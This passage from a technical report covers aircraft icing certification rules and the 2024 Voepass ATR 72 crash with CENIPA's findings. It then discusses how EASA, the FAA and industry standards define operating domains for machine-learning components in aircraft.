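Appendix D specifies the total water content, frozen and liquid, of deep storm clouds according to temperature, altitude and distance through the cloud. It is based on a theoretical model of the atmosphere. Boeing and the industry associations wanted the appendix extended to match newer incidents. The FAA knew of only one loss of airspeed data at or just beyond the edge of the appendix's altitude and temperature range, and thought it premature to change the envelope before the model had been checked against research flights. EASA also wanted the rule to cover every external probe that feeds the flight instruments. The FAA limited the rule to airspeed and angle of attack, saying that a broader rule would go beyond its proposal.

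An aircraft must be able to withstand ice crystals, and its manufacturer can't choose to rely on the crew to detect them and leave. The probe maker Goodrich suggested allowing that option, but the FAA replied that crews would not have time to get out before damage occurred. Temperature probes sometimes freeze over and give false readings before an engine loses power, but in the recorded events the power loss usually came very soon afterwards.

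At the time, no test facility could reproduce the full range of Appendix D, and the FAA allowed engine makers to argue for compliance by comparing their engines with ones that had already encountered ice crystals in service. According to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Engine Icing Working Group Industry Guidance on Means of Compliance*, the agency asked the industry in November 2016, nearly two years after the engine rule took effect, to help write guidance on showing compliance with it.

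### The 60,000-pound exemption

Section 25.1420 exempts aircraft of 60,000 pounds or more if air loads cannot move their controls, which is true of most large jets. The ATR 72, which weighs about 50,000 pounds and has unpowered ailerons, would not qualify.

Boeing, Airbus and Embraer, supported by Cessna, had asked the working group to exempt aircraft that weighed more than 60,000 pounds and had both fully powered controls and movable devices, such as slats, on the leading edge of the wing. They pointed out that no large transport still in production had had an accident or serious incident because of large droplets. They also argued that a given thickness of ice matters less on a bigger wing, and that air can't drag a fully powered aileron out of position the way it dragged the aileron at Roselawn.

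The majority included the pilots' union, the British and Canadian authorities, NASA, Saab and the FAA's own representatives. They doubted that the record of past aircraft would hold for future designs. They pointed out that weight is a poor guide to wing size because the ratio between the two varies. A powered aileron would stay where the pilot put it, but ice ahead of it could still make it less effective. Slat designs also vary too much to count as a single safeguard.

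The FAA then adopted the minority's exemption without the condition about leading-edge devices. It had found that covering the larger aircraft would cost more than it saved, because they had no record of the accidents the rule was meant to prevent. An estimate based on past accidents gives little value to preventing one that hasn't happened yet. The FAA can write special conditions for a future large design if unusual features make it more vulnerable, but someone has to recognise the problem first.

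The agency was more sceptical of the same kind of evidence about propellers. Two industry associations argued that no known event showed a safety problem with propeller icing in large droplets. The FAA answered that crews usually can't see ice on a propeller, so reports seldom mention it. It cited a 2001 incident near West Palm Beach in which an EMB-120, possibly in large droplets, had about twice the drag increase measured in icing tests, and propeller ice might have contributed. The FAA's tunnel tests had also shown that propellers lose more efficiency in large droplets.

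EASA had sided with the majority, and its rule has no weight exemption. A manufacturer can instead use what EASA calls comparative analysis, arguing that the new aircraft is similar to an existing fleet with a good record. According to Hood and Douglas, that fleet must have made at least two million flights without an accident or serious incident in large droplets. Canada and Brazil use the American exemption, although Canada's regulator had argued against it.

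Two million flights without an accident are weaker evidence that an aircraft can survive large droplets than the number suggests. If nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. For two million flights, that is 1.5 accidents per million. But only flights that met large droplets test whether the aircraft can survive them. If one flight in a thousand met them, the record contains 2,000 encounters, and the upper limit is about one accident per 670 encounters. The one-in-a-thousand figure is hypothetical, and the real frequency is poorly known, which also weakens the argument.

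The largest jet fleets have flown far more than two million times, so their record is much stronger. A smaller manufacturer may struggle to reach the threshold, because a hundred regional aircraft, each making six flights a day, need about nine years to do so.

The European approach seems better because the manufacturer has to explain why the old record applies to the new aircraft. Under the American rule, a jet qualifies if it is heavy enough and has powered controls, even if its design is radically unconventional. The Roselawn crash had already shown that the good record of large jets in icing did not apply to the ATR.

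### Missing test tools

Hood and Douglas report that more than ten years after Appendix O became law, no manufacturer had shown direct compliance with it for any aircraft. Manufacturers had instead relied on the weight exemption in the United States or comparative analysis in Europe. Some delay was inevitable, since a manufacturer that applied before January 2015 could use the older rules for several years. Even so, the result is unusual for a rule whose three options were meant to suit different kinds of aircraft.

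Manufacturers had warned of this during the rulemaking. Boeing said that validated tools for large droplets did not exist and that applicants would have to make very cautious assumptions, build new tunnels, or spend a long time looking for rare weather. The FAA disagreed that the tools were inadequate, though it accepted that few had been validated for freezing rain and that applicants would need engineering judgment.

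Icing tunnels have trouble with large droplets because the drops sink as they travel and are slow to reach the speed of the air. They also cool slowly, so they can reach the model as much as 10 °C warmer than the air and may not be supercooled at all. One study estimated that fixing these problems for drizzle alone would take a tunnel with a narrowing section 175 metres long. For clouds with a median drop size above 40 microns, the water content in existing tunnels can be up to four times the upper limit in Appendix O.

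The alternatives are not much better. The Air Force tanker that reproduced the ATR's ridge of ice could simulate only part of the drizzle range, and the Air Force has since retired it. Natural large droplets are so rare that a manufacturer could fly for months without finding the critical conditions. European projects have spent more than €24 million on Appendix O research, but most of that research did not cover freezing rain with a median droplet size above 40 microns.

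Manufacturers also need the answer early, because a large transport takes six to ten years to develop and its wing shape is fixed long before the first flight. If a test flight reveals dangerous ice at the end of the programme, changing the design is expensive. Hood and Douglas worry most about designs such as very long wings braced by struts, for which manufacturers have no similar fleet to cite.

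Even a manufacturer that chooses the detect-and-leave option must know what ice the aircraft will be carrying when it leaves. For an aircraft approved in part of Appendix O, Hood and Douglas count nine stages of ice build-up in the landing case, compared with three under Appendix C. The stages alternate between ordinary icing and large droplets, and no one has validated a program that can predict one kind of ice forming on top of the other. Engineers must also assume that the aircraft holds for 45 minutes in conditions derived from samples averaged over five minutes at most.

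Hood and Douglas's account of the tools is credible, even though they are arguing for an easier route to approval that would benefit their employer. The working group had the same concerns in 2005, and the FAA states in its guidance that flight testing may have to be the main method for freezing rain.

Hood and Douglas note that the best current programs predict that large droplets would leave rough ice over much of a big jet's wing, including areas that no ice protection can reach. Such ice should have caused accidents or serious incidents in large jets, but none is known. They suggest three explanations: the programs may overestimate the ice, features such as heated leading edges may protect large jets, or the margins from Appendix C certification may be enough. If either of the last two is right, the exemption for large aircraft is fairly safe, at least for conventional designs. If the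 programs are wrong, they are a poor basis for approving anything new. Nobody has published measurements of large-droplet ice on a big jet in flight that would settle the question.

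## Detecting severe icing and leaving it: procedures and the 2024 Voepass crash

The ATR 72 and most other turboprops in airline service predate Appendix O. Their crews may fly in ordinary icing but must notice when it becomes severe and leave it, much as crews would under the later detect-and-leave option. This depends on recognising the change in time, which the crew of Flight 4184 had no reliable way to do.

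### The visual signs of 1996

In January 1996 the FAA proposed to ban 18 groups of aircraft from flying in freezing rain and freezing drizzle, and listed visual signs that crews could use to recognise these conditions. *Airworthiness Directives; Empresa Brasileira de Aeronautica, S.A. (EMBRAER) Model EMB-120 Series Airplanes* (1996), the final order for one of those types, includes the FAA's replies to comments on all 18 proposals.

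The manufacturer Raytheon objected that freezing drizzle doesn't always produce more ice than an aircraft can handle, and that other conditions sometimes do. The FAA largely agreed and replaced most references to freezing rain and drizzle with "severe icing", which it had the flight manuals define by the visual signs.

Unlike Appendix C, which describes the weather, the 1996 limit describes the condition of the aircraft, which a pilot can see. Its disadvantage is that the crew learns about the boundary only after crossing it, when ice has already formed.

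Airlines worried about cancellations. One calculated that it would have had to cancel nearly 75% of its flights that January to avoid all forecast or actual freezing rain and drizzle. The FAA replied that the orders did not ban takeoff into such forecasts, but required crews to leave severe icing once a sign of it appeared. Crews had to ask air traffic control immediately for priority handling so that they could change route or altitude.

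Other commenters thought it improper to issue an airworthiness directive about conditions the aircraft were not certified for. The agency answered that aircraft encounter such conditions during their normal service lives and that crews had no other way to recognise them. It considered this lack of information the unsafe condition.

For the ATRs, the order listed only ice on the side window. Their handbook now has four main signs, according to the final report that Brazil's accident investigation centre, CENIPA, published in July 2026 on the crash of Voepass Flight 2283. Any one of them is enough:

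- Ice covers all or much of the unheated side window.
- The aircraft can't stay at least 10 knots above its minimum icing speed.
- At that speed, it can't climb at more than 100 feet a minute.
- It vibrates abnormally.

The minimum icing speed is the lowest speed for manoeuvring in icing with the flaps up and a shallow bank. It depends on the aircraft's weight, and pilots mark it with a red pointer on the airspeed indicator. The handbook also lists supporting signs of severe icing, such as drops that splash on the windshield and ice under the wing behind the de-icing boots.

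### Forecasts and ice detectors

Forecasts give the earliest warning but cover very large areas. The two severe-icing warnings in force when Flight 2283 crashed covered large parts of southern and southeastern Brazil, from 12,000 to 21,000 feet. Such warnings are also common. CENIPA counted 25 for the state of São Paulo in August 2024 and 24 in August 2023, and the level they affected most was 17,000 feet. An aircraft may well cross one of these areas without meeting severe icing, so crews can easily come to discount the warnings.

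The ATR 72 has two ice detectors. One is a probe outside the captain's window, shaped so that it collects ice before the rest of the aircraft and loses it last. Crews may consider the aircraft clear of ice only when the probe is clear.

The other is an electronic sensor under the left wing that vibrates at a known frequency. Ice changes the frequency, which turns on an amber light and sounds a chime. A heater then runs for seven seconds to clear the sensor, and a new 60-second detection cycle begins. If ice builds up slowly, this repeated freezing and heating can keep the light off while unheated parts of the aircraft go on collecting ice. ATR warns operators about this in its manual.

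Neither device measures drop size, so both can show that the aircraft is in icing but not whether the icing is outside its approval.

### Inferring ice from lost speed

ATR's Aircraft Performance Monitoring system is a runtime monitor that checks for the effect of ice on the aircraft's performance and does not check the weather. It uses the aircraft's weight, engine data and flight conditions to calculate the drag and speed expected of an ice-free aircraft, then compares these figures with the actual ones.

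At constant power, and with everything else unchanged, speed varies roughly with the inverse cube root of the drag coefficient:

V₂ = V₁ × (C₁/C₂)^⅓

If ice raises the drag coefficient by 28%, an aircraft cruising at 206 knots slows to about 190. The real loss is larger, because a slower wing needs a steeper angle to the airflow to support the same weight, which adds drag.

In 2005 the French authority reported that some ATR crews had stayed in severe icing, either because they did not recognise it or because they chose to continue. In every case it had reviewed, following the procedures would have kept the flight safe. It therefore strongly recommended that operators fit the monitor, and EASA made it compulsory on all ATR 42s and 72s in 2009.

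CENIPA gives these conditions for its three alerts in cruise, in the version fitted to the Voepass aircraft:

| Alert | Extra drag | Speed | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise speed low (blue light) | 10% | 10 knots below expected | Monitor speed and icing |
| Degraded performance (steady amber light, chime) | 22%, or 28% | 20 knots below expected, or 15 | Stay at least 10 knots above minimum icing speed, aim for 30 above, and change the flight path as necessary |
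| Increase speed (flashing amber light, chime) | 22% | 10 knots above minimum icing speed | Accelerate to 30 knots above it, then follow the severe-icing procedure |

The severe-icing procedure begins with steps that pilots must memorize. They fly at least 30 knots above the minimum icing speed, select maximum continuous power and set the propellers to full speed. They then descend, hold the controls firmly and disconnect the autopilot. If the aircraft still can't reach the required speed, they limit the bank angle, leave the icing and tell air traffic control.

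Viala, Cizabuiroz and Jouas, in *Prevent Loss Of Control In Flight*, an undated set of ATR safety slides, count 30 incidents of lost performance and two accidents. Their advice is simpler than the handbook's. A crew in cruise should change route after losing 10 knots, descend after losing 20, and declare an emergency and descend if the speed falls to 10 knots above the minimum icing speed.

They also advise pilots to choose an altitude at which the aircraft can cruise at least 40 knots above its minimum icing speed, which leaves time to react. In their example, a 21-tonne aircraft has a minimum icing speed of 162 knots, so it should cruise at 202 knots or more. This limits it to 18,000 feet on a day 5 °C warmer than standard.

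### Why crews must disconnect the autopilot

An autopilot set to hold altitude can hide the effects of ice. As the aircraft slows, the autopilot raises the nose to maintain lift and trims the elevator to keep it there. The altitude stays the same, and a pilot whose hands are off the controls can't feel the change.

When the stall warning operates, the autopilot disconnects automatically. The pilots must then take over an aircraft that is slow and trimmed nose-up. If it is turning, the ailerons also move suddenly towards neutral, because the autopilot is no longer holding them in place. Disconnecting the autopilot earlier lets the pilots feel the control forces while the aircraft still has some margin above stall speed.

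Turning makes this worse. In a level turn at bank angle φ, the wing has to produce more lift than the aircraft's weight, so the stall speed rises by a factor of 1/√(cos φ). The increase is about 2% at 15 degrees, 6% at 27 degrees and 9% at 32 degrees. An iced aircraft that stalls at 140 knots with its wings level would stall at about 148 knots in a 27-degree turn.

The ATR's autopilot normally banks up to 27 degrees and has a low-bank setting of 15 degrees. The low setting isn't available while the autopilot is following a programmed route, so the crew must first choose another steering mode to use it.

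### A fault that nobody recorded

On the night of August 8, 2024, the crew of a Voepass ATR 72-500 got fault warnings from the de-icing boots on both wings. They reset the system three times, although ATR's procedure after one failed reset was to switch the system off and leave icing conditions. CENIPA heard in interviews that the crew told the night mechanics about the fault, but nobody entered it in the aircraft's technical log. The boots got only an external look during the overnight inspection. The next morning a second crew had the same fault on the right wing and did not record it either.

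The entry would have barred the aircraft from flying into known or forecast icing. Its minimum equipment list, which sets out what may be out of order on a flight, allowed it to fly without working boots only outside those conditions. The dispatch papers listed ten other defects, including several passenger seats and the first officer's windshield wiper. The defective wiper alone should have prevented the flight to São Paulo that followed, because rain was forecast there, but CENIPA found that the wiper played no part in the crash.

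Pilots at Voepass often left faults out of the log. According to CENIPA, the company informally encouraged this because an entry could ground an aircraft. Mechanics worked under heavy pressure to release aircraft overnight. Brazil's civil aviation agency, ANAC, had issued ten notices about the airline's de-icing systems between 2022 and 2024, and the airline had replaced the de-icing boots across its fleet in the first half of 2024.

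On the morning of the crash, before Flight 2283, the same crew flew the aircraft from São Paulo to Cascavel, in the state of Paraná, and the boots failed again. As the aircraft approached 16,000 feet, the degraded-performance and increase-speed alerts came on together. Its speed fell to 161 knots, 6 knots below the minimum icing speed for the weight the crew had entered.

The crew asked for a lower altitude because of ice, and controllers approved it promptly. They descended to 14,000 feet at 1,500 feet a minute with the wings level. The aircraft sped up, and the alerts stopped about two and a half minutes after they started.

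This was the right manoeuvre, but the crew carried out only part of the procedure. They kept the autopilot on and stayed in icing with faulty boots. The detector registered ice five more times, and they later climbed to 17,000 feet before landing at Cascavel. They did not record the fault. The flight gave them good evidence that descending worked, but it may also have led them to think they could fly through the alerts without serious consequences.

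### Flight 2283

At Cascavel, the dispatcher gave the crew a forecast of severe icing along the route between 12,000 and 21,000 feet, and ordered 311 kilograms of extra fuel because of the weather. The flight plan still put the aircraft at 17,000 feet, the highest level allowed with one of its two air-conditioning units out of order. The aircraft took off for São Paulo at 11:58 local time with 58 passengers and four crew.

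About 17 minutes later, forecasters issued the two warnings that best matched the flight. Brazilian rules at the time required dispatchers to give pilots new weather information during a flight, but CENIPA found no attempt by the airline's control centre to adapt the flight to the forecast. In January 2026 ANAC made the captain responsible for seeking such information, and CENIPA has asked it to reconsider the change.

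The electronic detector also registered ice about 17 minutes into the flight, as the aircraft climbed through 13,000 feet. The crew switched on the boots, which triggered a fault warning 39 seconds later, and the crew then switched them off. The first officer said that the fault was not in the log and that they would have to fly at 11,000 feet to avoid icing. The cockpit recorder picked up no reply, and the crew continued to 17,000 feet.

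The performance monitor gave eight low-cruise-speed warnings over the next hour. The aircraft was flying at 188 to 196 knots, compared with the 204 to 208 the monitor had calculated. Five of the warnings came during about 41 minutes in which the electronic detector registered no ice, so in this case lost speed was a more sensitive sign of icing than the detector. The crew, who spent some of the flight in personal conversation, made no recorded comment on any of the warnings.

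About ten minutes before the stall, the electronic detector registered ice again. The first officer said he had forgotten the de-icing system, and the captain said he had switched everything on, but the de-icing boots were still off. During the 84-minute flight, the crew had the boots switched on for only about three minutes.

These are the last alerts from the performance monitor, which at that stage calculated a normal cruising speed of about 206 knots:

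| Alert | Speed (knots) | Extra drag | Time before stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise speed low | 191 | 16.5% | 2 min 28 s |
| Degraded performance | 185 | 27% | 1 min 42 s |
| Increase speed | 171 | 44% | 13 s |

When the first of these came on, the first officer was on the radio to the company, arranging a wheelchair for a passenger. The crew had reached their planned descent point, but controllers kept them at 17,000 feet because of other aircraft below. During the degraded-performance alert, the captain began briefing the arrival. The first officer then said there was "quite a lot of ice" and switched on the boots. The captain replied that they weren't working, and the first officer read the descent checklist.

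Controllers told the crew to expect a descent in two minutes. The crew did not ask for an immediate descent or declare an emergency, and they left the engines at cruise power.

The autopilot then began a right turn at 171 knots towards the next waypoint. The increase-speed alert came on eight seconds later, and four seconds after that the crew switched off the boots. CENIPA inferred that they had mistaken the alert for another de-icing fault. This seems likely, because both produced the same chime and amber caution light, and the crew had heard that chime many times.

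The autopilot overshot its intended bank angle, and the aircraft banked to 32 degrees. As the aircraft began to lose altitude and shake, the crew increased power, their first response to the loss of speed. The stall warning activated at an angle of attack of 11.2 degrees, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft rolled left at about 40 degrees per second.

At that rate, a point 10 metres out on the left wing moved down at about 7 metres a second. If the aircraft's true airspeed was about 110 metres a second, this added about 3.6 degrees to the angle at which the air met that part of the wing. CENIPA concluded that the roll caused by the disconnection, combined with the ice, stalled the left wing. The aircraft banked 52 degrees.

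The nose dropped, which briefly reduced the angle of attack. Both pilots had been trained to push forward on the controls, but they then pulled back, possibly because they were startled. At 15.3 degrees, the stall-protection system pushed the nose down. The first officer pulled against it hard enough to disconnect the two halves of the elevator.

The rudder then swung from 8 to 23 degrees right in half a second. The investigators could not determine whether a pilot had pressed the pedal or ice on the tail fin had reversed the forces on the rudder. ATR had flown with artificial ice on the fin and found no such effect at sideslip angles up to 10 degrees. CENIPA pointed out that those tests did not reproduce severe icing at a high angle of attack.

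The aircraft entered a flat spin, made five turns in 68 seconds and crashed into a residential area of Vinhedo, in the state of São Paulo. All 62 people aboard died.

### Findings and changes

CENIPA listed 19 factors and did not rank them. It judged that 15 had contributed to the crash, including the pilots' handling of the controls, their attention and coordination, the unrecorded fault, the flight planning, the airline's culture and ANAC's oversight. It could not determine whether the other four had contributed: training, the captain's emotional state, the personal problems the pilots discussed, and the design of the increase-speed alert.

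It found that the choice of altitude when planning the flight had contributed to the aircraft operating in conditions "for which it was not certificated". The dispatcher and control centre had not properly considered the forecast, and the pilots had accepted the plan.

The airline's flight data help to explain why the crew ignored the alerts. Of 15,365 flights by Voepass's ATRs over a year, 10.9% had at least one alert from the performance monitor, the highest rate among the operators CENIPA compared. Increase-speed alerts occurred on 0.6% of the flights, or about 90. On one of these, the speed fell to 5 knots below the minimum icing speed and recovered only when the aircraft descended. Pilots at the airline had come to expect that an alert that should have meant immediate danger would usually pass.

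The monitor's design also contributed to this. Voepass often flew its aircraft too high to reach the speed that the monitor's calculation assumed, so they cruised 5 to 10 knots below it even without much ice. A small rise in drag was then enough to trigger the blue light. If the aircraft was slow enough, the two amber alerts could come on together, and the manual did not tell crews which to deal with first.

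In one of four recommendations to EASA, CENIPA asked the agency to work with ATR on a degraded-performance procedure that would require crews to restore speed immediately to 30 knots above the minimum icing speed. Flight 2283 would have had to accelerate from 185 to 195 knots, with 1 minute 42 seconds left before the stall warning. CENIPA also asked EASA to consider making "increase speed" a red warning, improving the procedures on bank angle, and recording more flight data.

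A stricter procedure would probably help a crew that had noticed the alert but was unsure how urgent it was, and would help less if the crew had stopped paying attention to the monitor. The Voepass crew also did not carry out the increase-speed response, although it was already a memory item.

ATR had revised the monitor, and EASA had certified the new version, before the report came out. The new version works throughout the flight and compares speed with the minimum icing speed instead of the expected cruising speed. Some alerts stay on for 60 seconds after the conditions that trigger them end, to prevent flickering. When ATR ran data from the accident flight through the new software, it produced fewer low-cruise-speed warnings and an additional degraded-performance alert about 27 minutes before the one the crew received. ATR presented the revision as an improvement, not as a fix for a system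 that had failed to meet its requirements. The increase-speed alert was still only a caution in July 2026.

Viala and colleagues also list plans for better ice detection near 0 °C and for low-speed protection when the autopilot is on. The low-speed protection could be especially useful because it might not depend on a busy crew recognising one chime among many.

### The two ATR 72 crashes

In 1994 the boundary was poorly known and hard to see. By 2024 pilots had a published list of the signs of severe icing and a rehearsed procedure for leaving it, and both pilots of Flight 2283 had practised severe icing in a simulator within the previous ten months. The forecast included the altitudes to avoid, and the aircraft alerted the crew repeatedly. The ailerons kept working normally after the stall, with no sign of the reversal that brought down Flight 4184.

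People therefore had much less excuse for crossing the boundary now that it was better understood, but they still crossed it for the same reasons. Voepass's pilots had crossed it so often without an accident that they treated the alerts as routine, much as crews before Roselawn had treated approval for flight in icing as covering all icing.

Nobody measured the drops that Flight 2283 encountered, which complicates the comparison. CENIPA based its finding of severe icing on the forecasts, an atmospheric sounding and the aircraft's loss of performance. But severe icing is icing that the ice protection can't remove, and this aircraft's boots were off for nearly the whole flight, so ordinary icing might have caused a similar loss of speed.

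The finding that the aircraft was outside its certification doesn't depend on settling this. Its flight manual approved it for icing only if the required equipment was installed and working. When the boots failed, the approved region shrank and no longer included cloud that it had covered the day before. The dispatcher at Cascavel could not have learned this from the weather and had to rely on a log with no entry for the boots.

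## Defining an operating domain for a learned component

A learned component's limits can shrink when other equipment fails, as Flight 2283's icing approval did. They may also depend on the weather and on what the aircraft is doing. Aviation guidance handles this by starting with the whole aircraft's limits and dividing them among its systems.

### From the aircraft's domain to the model's

Kaakai and colleagues start with the operational domain, which covers all foreseeable conditions in which the whole product should work. Engineers write this domain down as requirements, then allocate them to systems, subsystems and individual components. Each receives the part of the domain in which it has to work, called its ODD.

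A learned component contains one or more trained models, plus conventional software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. A model can have a smaller ODD than the component, provided the conventional software recognises the conditions the model can't handle and uses another method for them. A model's ODD can also be larger than the component's, which gives the model some margin.

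Three groups of parameters describe a domain at any of these levels:

- Environment: conditions outside the aircraft, such as air temperature, wind, ice and dust. For a camera system, they include brightness and contrast.
- Operation: what the aircraft is doing, such as its altitude, Mach number (its speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) and angle of attack.
- System health: whether the function must still work after a failure, such as a broken sensor or a damaged control surface.

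Each parameter has a range of allowed values and, where it matters, a record of how often each value occurs. Together, the ranges form a box, but the real domain is often smaller because some combinations of allowed values never happen.

### A takeoff function

To illustrate this, Kaakai and colleagues take a simplified flight envelope with only two parameters, altitude and Mach number. They allocate the slow, low part of it to a learned component that works during takeoff. The example involves three different domains:

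| Domain | Mach number | Altitude (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| Component, as specified | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 |
| Model inside it | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 |
| Component, as operated | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 |

The model's domain extends no lower than sea level because the designers have too little data on takeoffs from airfields below it. The component must still handle a takeoff at −500 feet, but the conventional software must not pass the inputs for that takeoff to the model.

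The problem in the last row of the table appears only after the component enters service. Heavy aircraft, such as freighters, often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. Either the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft, or they missed a requirement and the upper limit should have been Mach 0.5. In the second case, they would need to correct the document and also train the model on data from faster takeoffs, because it has learned only from takeoffs up to Mach 0.4.

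### Six kinds of data

Kaakai and colleagues sort the data a model might meet into six categories. These examples are all relative to the model's domain:

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data inside the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
| Corner case | Two or more parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
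| Outlier | Data outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet |
| Inlier | Invalid data that an error has moved inside | Mach 0.35 at 2,000 feet, when the true altitude is 20,000 |
| Novelty | Data inside the written domain that a missing parameter would have excluded | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet, in unusually warm air |

The same point can belong to different categories for the model and the component. Mach 0.1 at 0 feet is an edge case for the model but nominal for the component, whose domain extends below sea level. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model and a corner case for the component.

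Some corners of the domain are impossible to reach. An aircraft at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet would have to be standing on a runway at that altitude, and no runway is that high. Kaakai and colleagues exclude this corner from the domain and treat it as a kind of outlier.

Inliers come from mistakes such as a wrong unit or a lost zero. In the table's example, the model would respond as if the aircraft were at 2,000 feet, and the number itself would look normal. A second, independent altitude source could reveal the error.

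### Why a monitor may miss novelty

The novelty example depends on air temperature, which the two-parameter domain omits. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft at the same true airspeed has a lower Mach number on a hot day. Kaakai and colleagues have the model respond to Mach 0.3 as if it were Mach 0.225. The size of that gap is illustrative, since temperature alone could produce it only if the air at 14,000 feet were about 190 °C. Air 30 °C warmer than standard would reduce Mach 0.3 to about Mach 0.284.

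Smaller errors can still matter, as they would for a model that predicts the length of a takeoff run from the airport's altitude and the Mach number at lift-off. At 5,000 feet the standard temperature is about 5 °C. On a 35 °C day, the same Mach number corresponds to a true speed about 5% higher. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the aircraft needs about 11% more runway even with the same thrust, and engines usually produce less thrust in hot air. The model would predict the same takeoff run on both days because its two inputs are the same.

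A monitor that checks those two numbers against their limits will find nothing wrong either. Kaakai and colleagues argue that if a monitor could detect such data, the designers would already have made the relevant feature a parameter of the domain, and the data would no longer count as novelty. They therefore rely mostly on finding the right parameters during development.

The argument is sound for a monitor that checks only the listed parameters, but it is too strong for monitors in general. Kaakai and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor can sometimes catch the effects of novelty, if the model's output leaves its expected range. The ATR's performance monitor similarly detects lost speed without any information about the cloud. But this kind of monitor reacts only after the unlisted condition has begun to do harm, and it would miss a takeoff prediction that was 11% short but otherwise plausible.

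### Sorting the icing cases

The drizzle that Flight 4184 encountered counts as an outlier because its drop diameter exceeded Appendix C's limit. The ice crystals that blocked Air France 447's airspeed probes are closer to novelty, because Appendix C does not list the relevant variable, the amount of frozen water in the cloud. A cloud made entirely of ice crystals has zero liquid water content, so it would look harmless on the listed variables.

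Neither case fits perfectly. Because Appendix C lists only the median drop diameter, a cloud containing drizzle can lie inside the written limits. The danger comes from the spread of drop sizes, which those limits leave out, so the cloud is a case of novelty. In Appendix O, the FAA responded by describing the whole spread, which is the kind of added parameter that Kaakai and colleagues recommend after a discovery in service. Air France 447 was flying 5,000 feet above the top of Appendix C's altitude range, so it was also an outlier. Ice crystals at 25,000 feet, within that range, would be a cleaner example of novelty.

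The categories are also a poor guide to what a crew can notice. In principle an outlier is easier to detect than novelty, because somebody has written down the variable and its limit. But drop size was a listed variable, and the crew of Flight 4184 could not see it. Listing a variable helps a monitor only if the aircraft can measure it or infer it from something else.

Two other accidents are harder to classify. The missing log entry for Flight 2283's boots resembles an inlier, because a faulty record made an aircraft outside its limits appear to be within them. The rudder reversals on Flight 587 don't correspond to any single point, because the danger came from their order and timing. A domain made of separate data points can't represent such a sequence unless the designers add a parameter for recent history.

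### What EASA and the FAA ask for

In March 2024 EASA published the second issue of a concept paper on machine learning, which sets out the evidence applicants should expect to provide. It covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which can act automatically under a person's full oversight. EASA describes the paper as usable guidance but not definitive requirements.

EASA uses separate terms for the two levels of domain because aircraft-level limits are too coarse for selecting training data. For example, an aircraft's operational domain might specify visibility, but a component that reads camera images also needs limits on contrast and on blur caused by vibration. The applicant must define the parameters of the component's ODD and, where possible, trace each one to the aircraft's domain. The applicant must also set requirements for detecting inputs from outside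 the domain and for the data, including their origin, accuracy, completeness and representativeness.

The component's range for a parameter can be narrower than the aircraft's if the model performs well enough in only part of the aircraft's range. In exceptional cases, it can be wider, because training on a broader range may improve the model's performance. The limits of one parameter can also depend on the value of another.

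EASA expects specialists in the system and in machine learning to check whether the list of parameters is correct and complete. It also wants applicants to consider nominal data, edge and corner cases, outliers, inliers and novelties during development, the same categories that Kaakai and colleagues use. Expert review is probably the best available way to catch a missing parameter, but experts can be mistaken, as NACA's icing subcommittee was when it wrongly judged its work complete.

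EASA began with general guidance, while the FAA works through individual projects, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The FAA records each agreement in an issue paper, a document that settles how an applicant will show compliance on a novel point. In one early project, Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, used a small neural network in place of a heavy calculation to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins had to describe the network's ODD, training data and performance tests. The FAA approved the issue paper.

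The project was deliberately easy. Aviation grades equipment by the harm its failure could cause, from level A, the most serious, to level E, and the altitude adviser was level D. A pilot can ignore a poor recommendation. EASA will not at first accept learned components at levels A or B, and it limits applicants to models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. The FAA's first approvals will likewise be for models that stop learning before deployment.

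In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed six characteristics for which it expects requirements and evidence: precision, behaviour, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data. Completeness means that the data must cover the domain of valid inputs. Behaviour includes the model's output both inside its ODD (intended behaviour) and outside it (unintended behaviour).

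That definition works only if the ODD is right. A novelty input lies inside the written domain, so the FAA's wording would class the model's response to it as intended behaviour even if it is wrong. EASA's approach focuses more on how the applicant arrived at the domain, while the FAA's focuses more on how the finished model performs in it. An applicant needs both, because a careful process can still produce a poor model, and good test results are little evidence of how the model will perform in conditions that nobody thought to include.

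### A proposed rule and a draft standard

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, describe the task as a response to the European Union's AI Act and a way to enable the use of AI in aviation. The agency published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

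Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. By September 10, EASA had not issued its responses and the second proposal had not appeared, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

In June 2026, EASA (2026) invited comments until August 12 on a third issue of the concept paper. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and Level 3 systems, which may operate with the responsible person at a distance or absent. In a paper for a September meeting of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested that regulators ask applicants to state the boundaries of a system's intended domain and what the system should not be used for. Asking about excluded uses could reveal assumptions that a list of permitted ranges leaves unstated.

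The detailed methods are supposed to come from ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard by SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment. Kaakai and colleagues wrote their paper as part of the work on this standard. EASA expects industry standards to guide the choice of ODD parameters.

The joint committee was formed in 2019. It opened a draft for comment on August 1, 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That month the committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026, according to its slides for an FAA meeting, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of December 31. Supporting information, use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

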